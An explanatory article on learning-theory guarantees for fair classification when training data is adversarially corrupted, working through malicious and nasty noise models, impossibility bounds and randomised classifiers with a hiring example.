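# Fairness certificates from worst-case adversaries: what a robust fairness guarantee covers and what it does not

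## What a worst-case fairness certificate claims

A fairness certificate is a mathematical proof that a method for training classifiers yields a nearly fair classifier even when someone has tampered with part of the training data. Such proofs come from learning theory, the study of what programs can infer from examples and how reliably. They use an approach that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. The theorist assumes that an adversary places errors where they do the most damage, and limits which records the adversary may change, instead of describing how errors get into the data. Researchers in algorithmic fairness adopted this approach around 2021 because the records used to train programs for hiring, lending or assessing defendants often contain mistakes of unknown origin.

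Suppose a firm trains a program on 10,000 past job applications to choose which applicants to interview. Each application has a label recording the recruiters' verdict on whether the applicant was suitable. A majority group sent 9,000 of the applications and a minority group sent 1,000, and 400 of the minority applicants were in fact suitable. But the recruiters distrusted one college, which only minority applicants had attended, and marked all 120 suitable applicants from it as unsuitable. So 1.2 percent of the labels are wrong, and the firm doesn't know which ones or why. What can anyone still guarantee about the program's accuracy and its treatment of the two groups?

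### Records, classifiers and gaps

In the standard set-up, which Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, adopt, a record has three parts: features x (here, the application), a group a (0 for the minority, 1 for the majority) and a label y (1 for suitable, 0 for unsuitable). The clean distribution P is the population of correct records on which accuracy and fairness are meant to hold. A classifier h turns features into a decision, 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. The learner, meaning the training method, has to choose h from a fixed hypothesis class, for instance all rules that add up weighted points and compare the total with a threshold. The error rate of h is the probability that it gets a clean record wrong:

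R(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y)

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the rate of positive decisions:

D_par(h) = | P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) |

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose true label is positive:

D_opp(h) = | t_0(h) − t_1(h) |, where t_a(h) = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

Suppose the firm's classifier decides as follows, counted against the true labels.

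| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Suitable | 400 | 4,500 |
| Suitable and invited | 280 | 4,050 |
| Unsuitable and invited | 60 | 450 |
| Share of all applicants invited | 34% | 50% |
| Share of suitable applicants invited | 70% | 90% |

The demographic parity gap is 16 percentage points, the equal opportunity gap is 20 points and the error rate is 10.8 percent. Suppose the 120 suitable minority applicants whom the classifier rejects are the ones from the distrusted college. The firm's file lists them as unsuitable, so on that file the classifier appears to invite every suitable minority applicant, and the equal opportunity gap is 10 points in the minority's favour. The demographic parity gap stays at 16 points because it doesn't use labels.

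Two public datasets, COMPAS and Adult, recur in experiments on such methods. COMPAS is named after a tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it covers 11,757 people whom the tool scored before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset, added later arrests, and used them to label whether 7,214 of these people reoffended within two years (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). Adult has 48,842 records of individuals, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, 2021). *Retiring Adult* (2021) traces the records to the 1994 US census database and counts more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that use them.

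### From random flips to a nasty adversary

What can be proved about fairness depends on the corruption model, which specifies how clean records may be changed to produce the training records. Every corruption model below has a corruption rate α, the fraction of records that may be changed. Several papers write this rate as η.

The mildest model flips each label with the same probability α, below one half, and leaves features and group alone. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed it in 1988, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why learning survives it. A classifier disagrees with a training label in two cases: the label is right and the classifier errs, or the label is flipped and the classifier is right. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

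(1 − α) R(h) + α (1 − R(h)) = α + (1 − 2α) R(h).

At α = 0.2, two classifiers with true error rates of 5 and 10 percent disagree with 23 and 26 percent of the training labels. The gap narrows from 5 points to 3, but the order stays the same, so a learner given an upper bound on α can still find the better classifier. It just needs 1/(1 − 2α)² times as many records, or about 2.8 times as many here.

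Label flips that affect some records more often than others can change which classifier appears more accurate. In the hiring file, the classifier from the table disagrees with 960 labels, and a classifier that also invites the 120 college applicants disagrees with 1,080. Against the true labels, the first makes 1,080 mistakes and the second makes 960. A learner that trusts the file will pick the first, which is less accurate and less fair.

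The malicious adversary is much stronger. The process starts with n clean records and marks each one independently with probability α < 1/2. The adversary can then change the features, group and label of every marked record however it likes, but it must leave the other records untouched. Konstantinov and Lampert assume that it knows the clean data, the distribution and the learning method, and that it has unlimited computing power. If α is 5 percent, about 500 of the firm's records would be marked, and only about 50 of those would belong to the minority. The adversary could replace all 500 with forged minority applications, which would make about a third of the minority records false.

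*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) defines a nasty adversary that reads the whole clean dataset and then chooses which records to change, rather than having them selected at random as in the malicious model. Only the number of changes is random, with the same binomial distribution as the number of marked records in the malicious model.

This difference determines whether a model covers the hiring file. A malicious adversary cannot produce that file at any permitted rate. The coin leaves more than half of all records unmarked on average, so most of the 120 college applicants would keep their correct labels, but in the file none of them do. A nasty adversary can produce the file at a rate of 1.2 percent.

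For accuracy alone, the two adversaries are closer than this suggests. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, proved that if a fast algorithm can learn a class on every distribution against the malicious adversary, then some fast algorithm can do so against the nasty one at the same rate. The error grows from τ to about τ(1 − α) + α, according to Blanc (2026), *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. But when the algorithm has to work on only one fixed distribution, Blanc, Huang and colleagues found, under a standard cryptographic assumption, classes for which the tolerable rate of malicious corruption exceeds the tolerable rate of nasty corruption by an arbitrarily large factor.

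### The error that no learner can avoid

Random flips increase the amount of data a learner needs, but a malicious adversary reduces its accuracy in a way that more data can't fix. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that when an adversary corrupts examples at rate α, a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if α < ε/(1 + ε). The adversary can therefore force an error rate of α/(1 − α) on any learner, which is 5.3 percent when α is 5 percent, 11.1 percent when α is 10 percent, and 25 percent when α is 20 percent. The result holds for every class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which includes almost every class of interest.

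Diochnos gives a proof that needs only two kinds of applicant. Common applicants make up 1 − ε of the population, and both candidate rules classify them as suitable. Rare applicants make up the remaining ε, and only one rule classifies them as suitable. Whenever the coin marks a record, the adversary replaces it with a rare applicant with the wrong label. The training file then contains rare applicants with the right label at rate (1 − α)ε and with the wrong label at rate α. When α = ε/(1 + ε), these rates are equal, and the file looks the same whichever rule is true. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of ε. An adversary with a higher rate gets the same result by leaving some marked records unchanged.

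Learners can also reach this limit with empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels. If the hypothesis class is of limited complexity and contains a rule that is right on every clean record, then with enough data the method's error rate is at most about α/(1 − α) against the malicious adversary and about 2α against the nasty one. Blanc notes that these rates are the best possible for deterministic classifiers, but that randomised classifiers can do better.

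For the hiring file, the nasty bound on the error rate is 2.4 percent, or 240 mistakes in 10,000 applications. All 240 could be rejections of suitable minority applicants, of whom there are only 400. If the classifier also invited every suitable majority applicant, the equal opportunity gap would be 60 percentage points. So a bound on error is a poor substitute for a bound on unfairness when one group is small. Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that for some hypothesis classes, the malicious adversary can force excess unfairness on any learner.

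### From the adversary to the certificate

Why plan for so hostile an opponent when most bad data comes from carelessness or prejudice? Konstantinov and Lampert answer that a learner which holds up against a powerful adversary will also hold up "under any circumstances that are covered by the model". They wanted to escape a cat-and-mouse game in which each defence deals with one known attack until somebody devises another. A certificate in their sense has this form:

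*There is a learner such that, for every clean distribution, every adversary the model allows and every δ between 0 and 1, the classifier it returns satisfies the stated bound with probability at least 1 − δ.*

The order of the clauses matters. The designer fixes the learner before knowing the distribution or the adversary, so a single method has to work for every pairing of the two. Impossibility theorems instead show that for every learner there is a distribution and an adversary that defeat it, and the theorist may choose both to exploit that learner's weak points.

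Formally, an adversary is any function, random or not, that takes a clean file and returns a corrupted one of the same size. The statement doesn't mention motive or mechanism, so a tired clerk, a prejudiced recruiter, a botched database merge and a saboteur can each count as an adversary. The bound holds for every such function that stays within the model's limits. Kearns and Li had reasoned similarly. Valiant's theory of learning made no assumption about the distribution of examples, so it seemed odd to them to assume that errors take a convenient form, when a faulty transmission line, for example, can corrupt data in bursts.

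The inference is valid, but its condition may not hold. A shorter workshop version, *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021), describes the worst-case approach as "assumption-free" in nature. The approach makes no assumptions about what the changed records contain, but it does make assumptions about how many there are and how they were selected. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest that a trusted authority estimate the number by verifying a small random subset of the data. An audit of 500 of the firm's applications would find about six wrong labels, assuming the auditor can tell who was suitable, which would give an estimate near the true rate of 1.2 percent. The firm might then buy a learner certified against the malicious adversary at 2 percent and still have no guarantee, because the wrong labels all fell on one college.

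The certificate's generality also weakens its guarantee. If the firm's errors had been random flips at a rate of 10 percent, more data would have removed their effect. A certificate against the malicious adversary at that rate can never guarantee an error rate below 11.1 percent for a deterministic classifier, because the proof has to allow for a pattern of errors that this firm does not have.

### Six questions for any certificate

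Two certificates can share this logical form but cover quite different mistakes. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) also prove a guarantee for every distribution and every permitted adversary, but their main model concerns people whose group is recorded wrongly, for instance because they misreported it or software guessed it. Six questions show how the certificates differ.

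| Question | Konstantinov and Lampert | Celis and colleagues, main model |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a record may change? | Features, group and label | Group only |
| How many records? | Each with probability α | A fraction α |
| Who picks them? | Chance | The adversary, after seeing all of them |
| What quantity does the proof bound? | The error rate and the gap between two groups | The error rate and the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest |
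| Relative to what? | The best classifier in the class, judged on error and gap | The most accurate classifier in the class that meets a chosen fairness threshold |
| On which population? | The clean distribution | The clean distribution |

Neither adversary is a special case of the other. The hiring file falls outside the left-hand column because its wrong records were not selected at random, and outside the right-hand column because its mistakes are in the labels. Celis and colleagues extend their framework to the nasty adversary, and that extension would cover the hiring file.

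Fairness is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter. A program that invites everybody has no gap of either kind, whatever the adversary does, but in the firm's case its error rate is 51 percent. Certificates therefore bound error and unfairness together. They often bound only the excess unfairness, which is the amount by which the classifier's gap exceeds that of the comparison classifier, so the comparison classifier's own gap matters too. If the best rule in the class has a gap of 15 points, an excess of at most 2 points still permits a gap of 17. Some theorems only limit the gap to 1 or more, which guarantees nothing because a gap can never be larger than 1, or 100 points.

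A bound on the clean distribution helps the firm only if next year's applicants resemble its past applicants as correct records would describe them. The bound also depends on what counts as a correct record. In COMPAS, a correct label could mean an accurate record of arrests or of offences. The share of wrong labels may be small under one definition and large under the other, so α has no definite value until someone chooses a definition.

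## What can be guaranteed when training records are replaced arbitrarily

In the malicious adversary model, each training record is selected at random with probability α, and the adversary can rewrite the selected records however it likes. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that two simple learners always come within a stated distance of the best classifier in the hypothesis class, and that for some classes an adversary can keep any learner a stated distance away from that classifier. For the demographic parity gap, both distances grow roughly in proportion to α/P0, where P0 is the smaller group's share of the population. Group size matters because a hundred forged records can greatly change an average over 200 people but hardly change one over 8,000.

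### Two learners and their guarantees

Both learners see only the corrupted file. From it they can compute a classifier's measured error R̂(h) and measured gap D̂(h), which are its error rate and its demographic parity gap on that file. The first learner picks the classifier with the smallest value of

R̂(h) + λ D̂(h).

The user chooses the weight λ in advance. With λ = 1, a point of gap counts as much as a point of error, and with λ = 0 the learner ignores fairness. By Theorem 5 of the paper, the classifier ĥ that this learner returns satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

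R(ĥ) + λ D_par(ĥ) ≤ min [R(h) + λ D_par(h)] + 3α + 2λΔ + sampling error,

where Δ = 2α / (P0/3 + α).

The minimum is over the hypothesis class, and R and D_par are measured on the clean distribution. The theorem holds for every clean distribution, every malicious adversary and every class with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of decisions a class can produce. The sampling error shrinks towards zero as the file grows, but the terms 3α and 2λΔ stay the same.

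Suppose that α is 1 percent and the smaller group makes up 20 percent of the population. Then Δ is 0.26, and with λ = 1 the learner's sum of error and gap may exceed the best possible sum by up to 0.55. This guarantee is weak, because a classifier that ignores its input can do better. Inviting everybody and rejecting everybody both leave no gap, and one of the two is right at least half the time. So in any class that contains both of these constant classifiers, the better one has a sum of at most 0.5, which is lower than the guarantee ensures even when the best possible sum is zero.

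A bound on a sum also doesn't settle how the total divides between error and gap. The second learner, which the paper calls component-wise, handles the two separately. It lists the classifiers whose measured error is within 3α of the lowest measured error in the class, and those whose measured gap is within 2Δ of the smallest measured gap, with an allowance for sampling error in each case. It then returns any classifier that appears on both lists, or an arbitrary one if there is none. Unlike the first learner, it has to know α and P0. Theorem 7 gives it this certificate:

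*For every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension there is a learner, which knows α and P0, such that for every clean distribution on which one classifier h\* in the class has both the lowest error rate and the smallest demographic parity gap, every malicious adversary of rate α < 1/2 and every δ between 0 and 1, the classifier it returns has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate at most 6α above that of h\* and a gap at most 4Δ above that of h\*, apart from a sampling error that vanishes as the file grows.*

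The assumption about h\* is demanding because it requires one classifier to be both the most accurate and the fairest in the class. In the hiring example, 40 percent of minority applicants and 50 percent of majority applicants are suitable, so a rule that is always right has a gap of 10 points, while a rule that rejects everyone has no gap. If the class contains both rules, no classifier meets the assumption, and the certificate doesn't apply. The firm's point-scoring rules include rules that make the same decision for everyone, because a rule can give every feature a weight of zero. For such a class, the assumption holds only if the most accurate rule has no gap.

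The assumption suits the equal opportunity gap better. A rule that is right about everyone invites all suitable people in both groups, so it has no gap. Konstantinov and Lampert prove the same guarantees for this measure, with P0 replaced by P10, the share of the population that has a positive label and belongs to the smaller group, which here means the group with fewer positive labels. The firm's P10 is 0.04, since 400 of its 10,000 applicants are suitable and belong to the minority. If the class contains a perfect rule, h\* has no gap and the guarantee limits the whole gap instead of just the excess. For a finite class with a perfect rule, the paper also describes a third learner, which needs data in proportion to 1/α instead of 1/α² and keeps the gap to at most slightly more than 2Δ. With α at 0.1 percent and the firm's proportions, this limit is about 28 points.

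### How far forged records can move a group's rate

The guarantees for demographic parity rest on Lemma 1, which limits how far the adversary can shift the groups' rates of positive decisions in the file. Take one group and one classifier. Suppose the file contains C unmarked and B marked records from this group, and the classifier gives positive decisions to a share c of the unmarked records and a share b of the marked ones. The measured rate is

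(cC + bB) / (C + B),

and it differs from c by

B/(C + B) × |b − c|, which is at most B/(C + B).

In a file of 10,000 records with α = 0.01 and P0 = 0.2, the coin marks about 100 records and leaves about 1,980 minority records unmarked. The adversary does the most damage by turning all 100 marked records into minority records. If the classifier rejects every unmarked minority applicant and accepts every forged one, the measured rate is 100 in 2,080, or 4.8 percent, instead of zero. If it accepts 40 percent of the unmarked applicants, the same forgeries raise the measured rate to only 42.9 percent. The adversary could instead use its 100 records on the majority, but that would shift the majority's rate by at most 1.2 points.

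The unmarked records are a random sample of the clean distribution, because the coin flips did not depend on the records' contents. With enough data, c is therefore close to the group's true rate, so the measured gap of every classifier in the class is within about Δ of its true gap.

The true gap of the classifier that the second learner returns is at most Δ above its measured gap. Its measured gap is at most 2Δ above the smallest measured gap in the class, because the list includes only classifiers within that margin. The smallest measured gap is no larger than the measured gap of h\*, which is at most Δ above the true gap of h\*. The returned classifier's true gap is therefore at most 4Δ above that of h\*. The list needs the 2Δ margin because a narrower one might leave out h\*.

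### Two populations behind one file

Theorem 1 shows that for some hypothesis classes, neither a better learner nor a much larger training file can remove this error. The proof applies the technique behind Kearns and Li's limit on accuracy to fairness. In this technique, forged records make two different populations produce the same file.

The construction needs only four kinds of application, called profiles 1 to 4, and a class of two classifiers. The populations are U and V, and the classifiers are h_U and h_V.

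| Profile | In population U | In population V | h_U | h_V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority, suitable | Majority, suitable | Invite | Invite |
| 2 | Minority, unsuitable | Minority, unsuitable | Reject | Reject |
| 3 | Minority, suitable | Majority, unsuitable | Invite | Reject |
| 4 | Majority, unsuitable | Minority, suitable | Reject | Invite |

Each classifier makes no errors on the population it is named after. Profiles 3 and 4 each make up only α/(2(1 − α)) of the population, which is about 0.5 percent when α is 1 percent.

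In a file of 20,000 records, again with P0 = 0.2, the coin marks 200 on average. The adversary changes half of these to profile 3 and half to profile 4, and gives each record the group and label that its profile has in the other population. The table shows the file's average contents.

| Record in the file | Unmarked, if U is true | Forged, if U is true | Unmarked, if V is true | Forged, if V is true | Total in either case |
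|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1, majority, suitable | 15,740 | 0 | 15,740 | 0 | 15,740 |
| Profile 2, minority, unsuitable | 3,860 | 0 | 3,860 | 0 | 3,860 |
| Profile 3, minority, suitable | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Profile 3, majority, unsuitable | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Profile 4, majority, unsuitable | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Profile 4, minority, suitable | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

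The totals are the same whether the true population is U or V. The match is exact and does not depend on the averages, because every possible file, of any length, is equally likely under both. A million such records therefore give a learner no more information about which population produced them than a hundred would.

The learner has to return h_U or h_V. Since the files have the same distribution whether the population is U or V, it returns h_V with the same probability in both cases. If that probability is at least one half, the learner picks the wrong classifier at least half the time on U, and otherwise it does so on V. This holds for every learner, including one that tosses a coin, which is wrong half the time on both.

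Suppose U is true. Among the 19,800 unmarked records, h_U invites 100 of 3,960 minority applicants and 15,740 of 15,840 majority applicants, which gives a gap of 96.8 points. The classifier h_V invites no minority applicants and every majority applicant, so its gap is 100 points. It also misjudges 200 applicants, or 1 percent, while h_U misjudges none. The wrong choice therefore costs 1 point of accuracy and 3.2 points of fairness. In general the excess error is α/(1 − α), which is the limit that Kearns and Li had found, and the excess unfairness is

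α / (2 P0 P1 (1 − α)), where P1 = 1 − P0.

The second formula has the smaller group's share in the denominator. If the minority made up 2 percent of the population instead of 20 percent, the same 1 percent of corrupted records would produce an excess of 26 points. The formula holds until the excess reaches 100 points, which for a 20 percent minority happens when α is about 24 percent.

### Unfairness that accuracy does not reveal

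In the example above, the unfair classifier is also the less accurate one, so a firm with a clean test set could find it by counting mistakes. In Theorem 3, accuracy no longer identifies the unfair classifier. The theorem uses the same profiles and classifiers, but profiles 3 and 4 are now suitable in both populations, and only their groups differ between U and V. Profile 3 belongs to the minority and profile 4 to the majority in U, and the two groups are swapped in V.

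Each classifier now rejects one of the two rare profiles, so each makes the same share of mistakes, about 0.5 percent, in either population. No classifier in the class does better. But in U the classifier h_U still invites a few minority applicants, and h_V invites none. The adversary forges records of the rare profiles with the wrong group and the right label, which again makes the files from U and V indistinguishable. Every learner can thus end up with a classifier of the best possible accuracy whose excess unfairness is at least

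α / (2 P0),

or 2.5 points at α = 0.01 and P0 = 0.2. The proof in fact gives the same 3.2 points as before, and the theorem states a simpler, slightly lower figure.

Konstantinov and Lampert consider this the more worrying result for practice. Developers often notice when a model is inaccurate, but an accurate, biased model can stay in use for years, especially where privacy rules keep the system from recording people's groups. Because h_U and h_V are equally accurate, a firm would need the applicants' groups as well as their correct labels to tell the two apart.

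### From matching rates to usable numbers

Konstantinov and Lampert describe their limits as tight up to constant factors, meaning that when α rises or the smaller group shrinks, the guarantee and the limit grow at the same rate. When α is small, the guarantee in Theorem 7 is about 24α/P0 and the limit is about α/(2 P0 P1). The guarantee is therefore about 48 P1 times the limit, which is between 24 and 48 times, and about 38 times for a minority of 20 percent. Theorists can ignore this constant because it doesn't change the growth rate, but it can determine whether a certificate guarantees a user anything.

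The table gives figures for P0 = 0.2 and unlimited data. The last column uses a sharper version of Lemma 1.

| Corruption rate α | Excess gap that some class makes unavoidable | Excess gap that Theorem 7 allows | Excess gap with the sharper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 0.016 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.032 | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| 2% | 0.064 | 1.85 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 3.43 | 0.83 |

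At 1 percent corruption the certificate allows an excess of 1.04. Every classifier satisfies that, so the bound is vacuous. Setting 4Δ equal to 1 shows that this happens as soon as

α ≥ P0/21.

The threshold is just under 1 percent when the minority makes up 20 percent of the data. The hiring firm has a minority of 10 percent, so its threshold is 0.48 percent, or 48 records in 10,000. The threshold for the equal opportunity gap is P10/21, which is 19 records in 10,000 for the firm. The firm's file has 120 wrong labels, which exceeds both thresholds.

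The first learner does somewhat better under the same assumption. No classifier has a lower error or a smaller gap than h\*, so the excess error and excess gap are both at least zero, and a bound on their weighted sum also limits each of them. With α = 0.01, P0 = 0.2 and λ = 1, the excess gap is at most 0.55. This bound isn't vacuous, but it would be of little use to a firm because its classifier could still be up to 55 percentage points less fair than the best one.

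Much of the gap between the limit and the guarantee comes from rounding in the proof of Lemma 1. For the file of 10,000 records, the proof guards against chance variation by allowing for 150 marked records instead of the expected 100, and for only 990 unmarked minority records instead of 1,980. It also treats the majority as no larger than the minority. With these figures, the adversary could shift the two groups' rates by 0.14 in total. A last step, which only shortens the formula, raises this to 0.26. Without that step, the certificate at 1 percent would allow an excess of 0.56 instead of 1.04.

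Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a sharper limit. In a group that makes up a share r of the population, the adversary can change the rate of positive decisions by at most

α / ((1 − α) r + α).

For r = 0.2 and α = 0.01, this is 0.048, the same 100 in 2,080 as in the count above. With these values, the adversary gains nothing by dividing its records between the groups, so 0.048 also limits the change in the measured gap. A component-wise learner that used 0.048 in place of Δ would, with enough data, have an excess gap of at most four times that, or 0.19. That is six times the unavoidable 0.032, but it is still informative. The vacuous result at 1 percent therefore comes largely from how the proof was written and isn't forced by the malicious adversary.

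Sampling error is a bigger obstacle at low corruption rates. At α = 0.001 the certificate allows an excess of 0.12, but only with unlimited data. For a scoring rule with nine features, a minority of 20 percent and δ = 0.05, the formula in the proof of Theorem 7 gives a sampling error that falls below 1 only at about 6.5 million records and below 0.1 at about 850 million. For a dataset the size of Adult (48,842 records), it is about 9.6. Konstantinov and Lampert did not try to find the most data-efficient learners, and a careful analysis could probably reduce these figures a great deal. As it stands, though, the theorem gives no usable bound for datasets of ordinary size, even when almost all the records are correct.

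### How much the limits prove

In the unusual population that Theorem 1 concerns, almost every majority applicant is suitable and almost every minority applicant is unsuitable, so even a classifier that judges everyone correctly has a demographic parity gap of 97 points. The adversary makes this extremely unequal outcome slightly more unequal. A learner that always found the better classifier would have no excess unfairness, but it would still have the 97-point gap.

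The limit also depends on the hypothesis class. If the class included the rule that invites everybody, a learner could always return that rule and have no gap, but it would have a 20 percent error rate in population U. The theorem therefore states only that some class exists on which every learner fails. Blum and colleagues note that the class in the proof is synthetic and finite, and that the result applies only to proper learners, which must return a member of the class. They show that a learner can avoid some of the damage by randomising its decisions.

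The corresponding result for equal opportunity, Theorem 2, answers the objection about the odd population. It adds a fifth profile, so that both groups can have many suitable members, and each population again has a classifier that judges everyone correctly. This classifier invites all suitable people, so its equal opportunity gap is zero. The other classifier rejects the suitable minority applicants with one rare profile, and its gap is

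α / (2 (1 − α) P10).

With the firm's proportions and α at 1 percent, that is 12.6 points. So in some population where 4 percent of applicants are suitable members of the minority, as in the firm's case, a learner will choose an unfair classifier at least half the time, even though a perfectly fair and accurate one is available. If α reaches 7.4 percent, the adversary can force a gap of 100 points, where the classifier rejects every suitable minority applicant and invites every suitable majority applicant.

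Theorem 4 combines the equal opportunity gap with unchanged accuracy. Its bound contains an extra factor of 1 − P10/P11, where P11 is the share of the population that is in the other group and has a positive label. For the firm, this factor lowers the figure from 12.6 to 11.5 points. Konstantinov and Lampert believe the factor is a by-product of their proof, but they have no construction that avoids it.

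The limits mean that no learner can guarantee more for every class of a given kind. A particular firm's learner won't necessarily fail on its own data, because the limits depend on rare profiles that fit the class and an adversary who knows the population. Experiments are needed to find out how ordinary classifiers respond to bad data.

### What experiments find

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) illustrates, in a vehicle classifier, how harm to a small group can leave accuracy almost unchanged. The experiment changed 0.5 percent of the training labels by relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars. The trained classifier then mistook 96 percent of trucks for cars. Trucks made up about 3 percent of the data, and overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent. The relabelled records were all trucks, so the adversary picked its targets, as in the nasty model.

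For data about people, the results are more mixed. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, studied attacks on a shared model that several participants train without pooling their data. On Adult, one malicious participant raised the model's demographic parity gap from 0.37 to 0.44, and two raised it to 0.50, while accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.72. When the researchers divided the data among participants by an attribute, which left the classes badly imbalanced, two malicious participants raised the gap to 0.99, but accuracy also fell from 0.72 to 0.50. The malicious participants tampered with the updates they sent to the shared model, not with individual records, so the theorems above don't cover these attacks.

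Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, corrupted the training data itself. In their main comparison they added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones, so the poisoned share was one half, just outside the range α < 1/2 that the theorems allow. Across three datasets and four types of classifier, their attack increased the demographic parity gap by between 0.11 and 0.79. It also reduced accuracy by between 0.04 and 0.42, and a firm would probably notice the larger losses. An older attack that they ran for comparison came closer to the situation in Theorem 3. On COMPAS, with logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, it increased the gap by 0.155 while reducing accuracy by only 0.003.

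The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats attacks on fairness as a separate category from attacks on accuracy, and describes one that increases demographic parity violations without lowering overall accuracy. But researchers need to measure in each case whether accuracy falls. *Fairis* (2026) cautions that better-than-chance performance does not show that an attack would go unnoticed.

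Accidental errors sometimes have a similar effect. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments with medical images in which a random 25 percent of the ill patients in one group were relabelled as healthy. Where the images made the groups hard to tell apart, the classifier mostly recovered, because it learned the signs of disease from the other group's correct labels. Where the groups were easy to tell apart, accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group. The harm therefore depends on the features as well as the number of wrong labels, whereas a worst-case bound depends only on α and the group's size.

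### When chance does not pick the records

The nasty adversary can do everything the malicious one can, so the limits above also apply to it, but the guarantees do not. Konstantinov and Lampert leave open whether an adversary that chooses which records to replace can do substantially more damage to fairness than their limits show.

The proof fails for the hiring file because the 280 minority applicants it lists as suitable are not a random sample of the 400 who are. None of the 280 attended the college that the recruiters distrusted. All 280 labels are correct, so B in the lemma for equal opportunity is zero, and forged records contribute nothing to the measured rate. Yet for the classifier from the first example, the measured rate is 100 percent and the true rate is 70 percent.

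The recruiters caused this 30-point error without forging any records, by removing one kind of applicant from the positive labels. A malicious adversary could not cause an error that large at the same rate. If 120 of the 10,000 records were picked at random, about 395 suitable minority applicants would remain untouched. By forging 120 more, the adversary could shift the measured rate by at most 120 in 515, or 23 points.

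Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that nobody can guarantee fairness against every possible corruption of the data. They recommend collecting data more strictly and studying narrower corruption models. Their limits assume that the learner has only a single file of unknown quality, so even a small set of verified records can help. A narrower corruption model must include the errors that real datasets contain, yet be specific enough to make fair learning possible. For the hiring file, it might allow wrong labels in only one direction and only for one group.

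## Randomised classifiers under the same adversary

A malicious adversary can make a fair classifier look unfair by forging a few records from a small group. Blum and colleagues studied how much accuracy a learner loses by requiring a classifier to look fair on the corrupted data. They also let the learner use classifiers that decide partly at random. With these, the accuracy loss for demographic parity is at most proportional to α, but it remains much larger for some other definitions of fairness.

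### Repairing a gap with a coin

For every classifier h in the hypothesis class and all p and q between 0 and 1, the expanded class contains a classifier h_{p,q} that works as follows:

- with probability 1 − p, it returns h(x);
- with probability p, it ignores x and flips a coin that gives a positive decision with probability q.

The classifiers also take each person's group as input, so the learner can set p and q separately for the two groups. Konstantinov and Lampert's classifiers use only the features.

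Suppose a firm receives 10,000 applications, 20 percent of them from a minority, and 40 percent of the applicants in each group are suitable. It can choose from three rules: one that judges everyone correctly, one that invites everybody and one that rejects everybody. With α at 1 percent, the adversary can forge about 100 applications from minority candidates whom the correct rule would invite. This raises the rule's measured invitation rate for the minority to 42.9 percent, while the majority's stays at 40 percent. A learner that requires equal rates must discard the correct rule. The best remaining rule rejects everybody and is wrong about 40 percent of applicants.

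In the expanded class, the learner can keep the correct rule and set p = 0.067 and q = 0 for the minority. The classifier then rejects 6.7 percent of minority applicants at random, whatever their applications contain. This lowers the minority's rate on the file to 40 percent. Among real applicants, the classifier wrongly rejects 2.7 percent of the minority, or 0.54 percent of all applicants, so the forgeries reduce accuracy by about half a point instead of 40 points.

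This works for groups of any size. For a group with a share r of the population, the limit on the shift in its measured rate was α/((1 − α)r + α). To undo a shift, the learner needs to change decisions for at most the same fraction of the group. As a fraction of the whole population, that is at most r times the shift, which never exceeds α/(1 − α). The adversary can therefore shift a small group's measured rate by a large amount, but undoing the shift affects few people because the group is small.

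The proof by Blum and colleagues adds the accuracy losses from repairing the classifier in the two groups and bounds the sum by 2α/(1 − α). The learner also has to compare classifiers by their mistakes on the corrupted data, which can lose it another α/(1 − α). The total loss is at most 3α/(1 − α), or about 3 percentage points at 1 percent corruption. Even without a fairness requirement, a loss of order α is unavoidable.

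Randomisation also helps when accuracy is the only goal. When forged records make it impossible to tell which of two rules is right about a rare kind of applicant, a classifier that commits to one rule may be wrong about all of these applicants, while one that tosses a fair coin is wrong about half of them. Blanc proved that randomised classifiers can halve the guaranteed error of α/(1 − α) for every class of finite VC dimension.

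### The price of each fairness notion

The table gives the extra error that an adversary can force on a learner that enforces each notion on the corrupted data.

| Notion | Requirement | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Both groups have the same rate of positive decisions | Order α |
| Calibration | In each group, a share r of the people with score r have a positive label | Order α |
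| Equal opportunity | Both groups have the same rate of positive decisions among people with a positive label | Order √α |
| Equalized odds | As for equal opportunity, and also among people with a negative label | Constant |
| Predictive parity | Among people with a positive decision, both groups have the same share of positive labels | Constant |

At 1 percent corruption, √α is 10 percent. A constant loss doesn't shrink with α, provided that the smaller group shrinks along with it.

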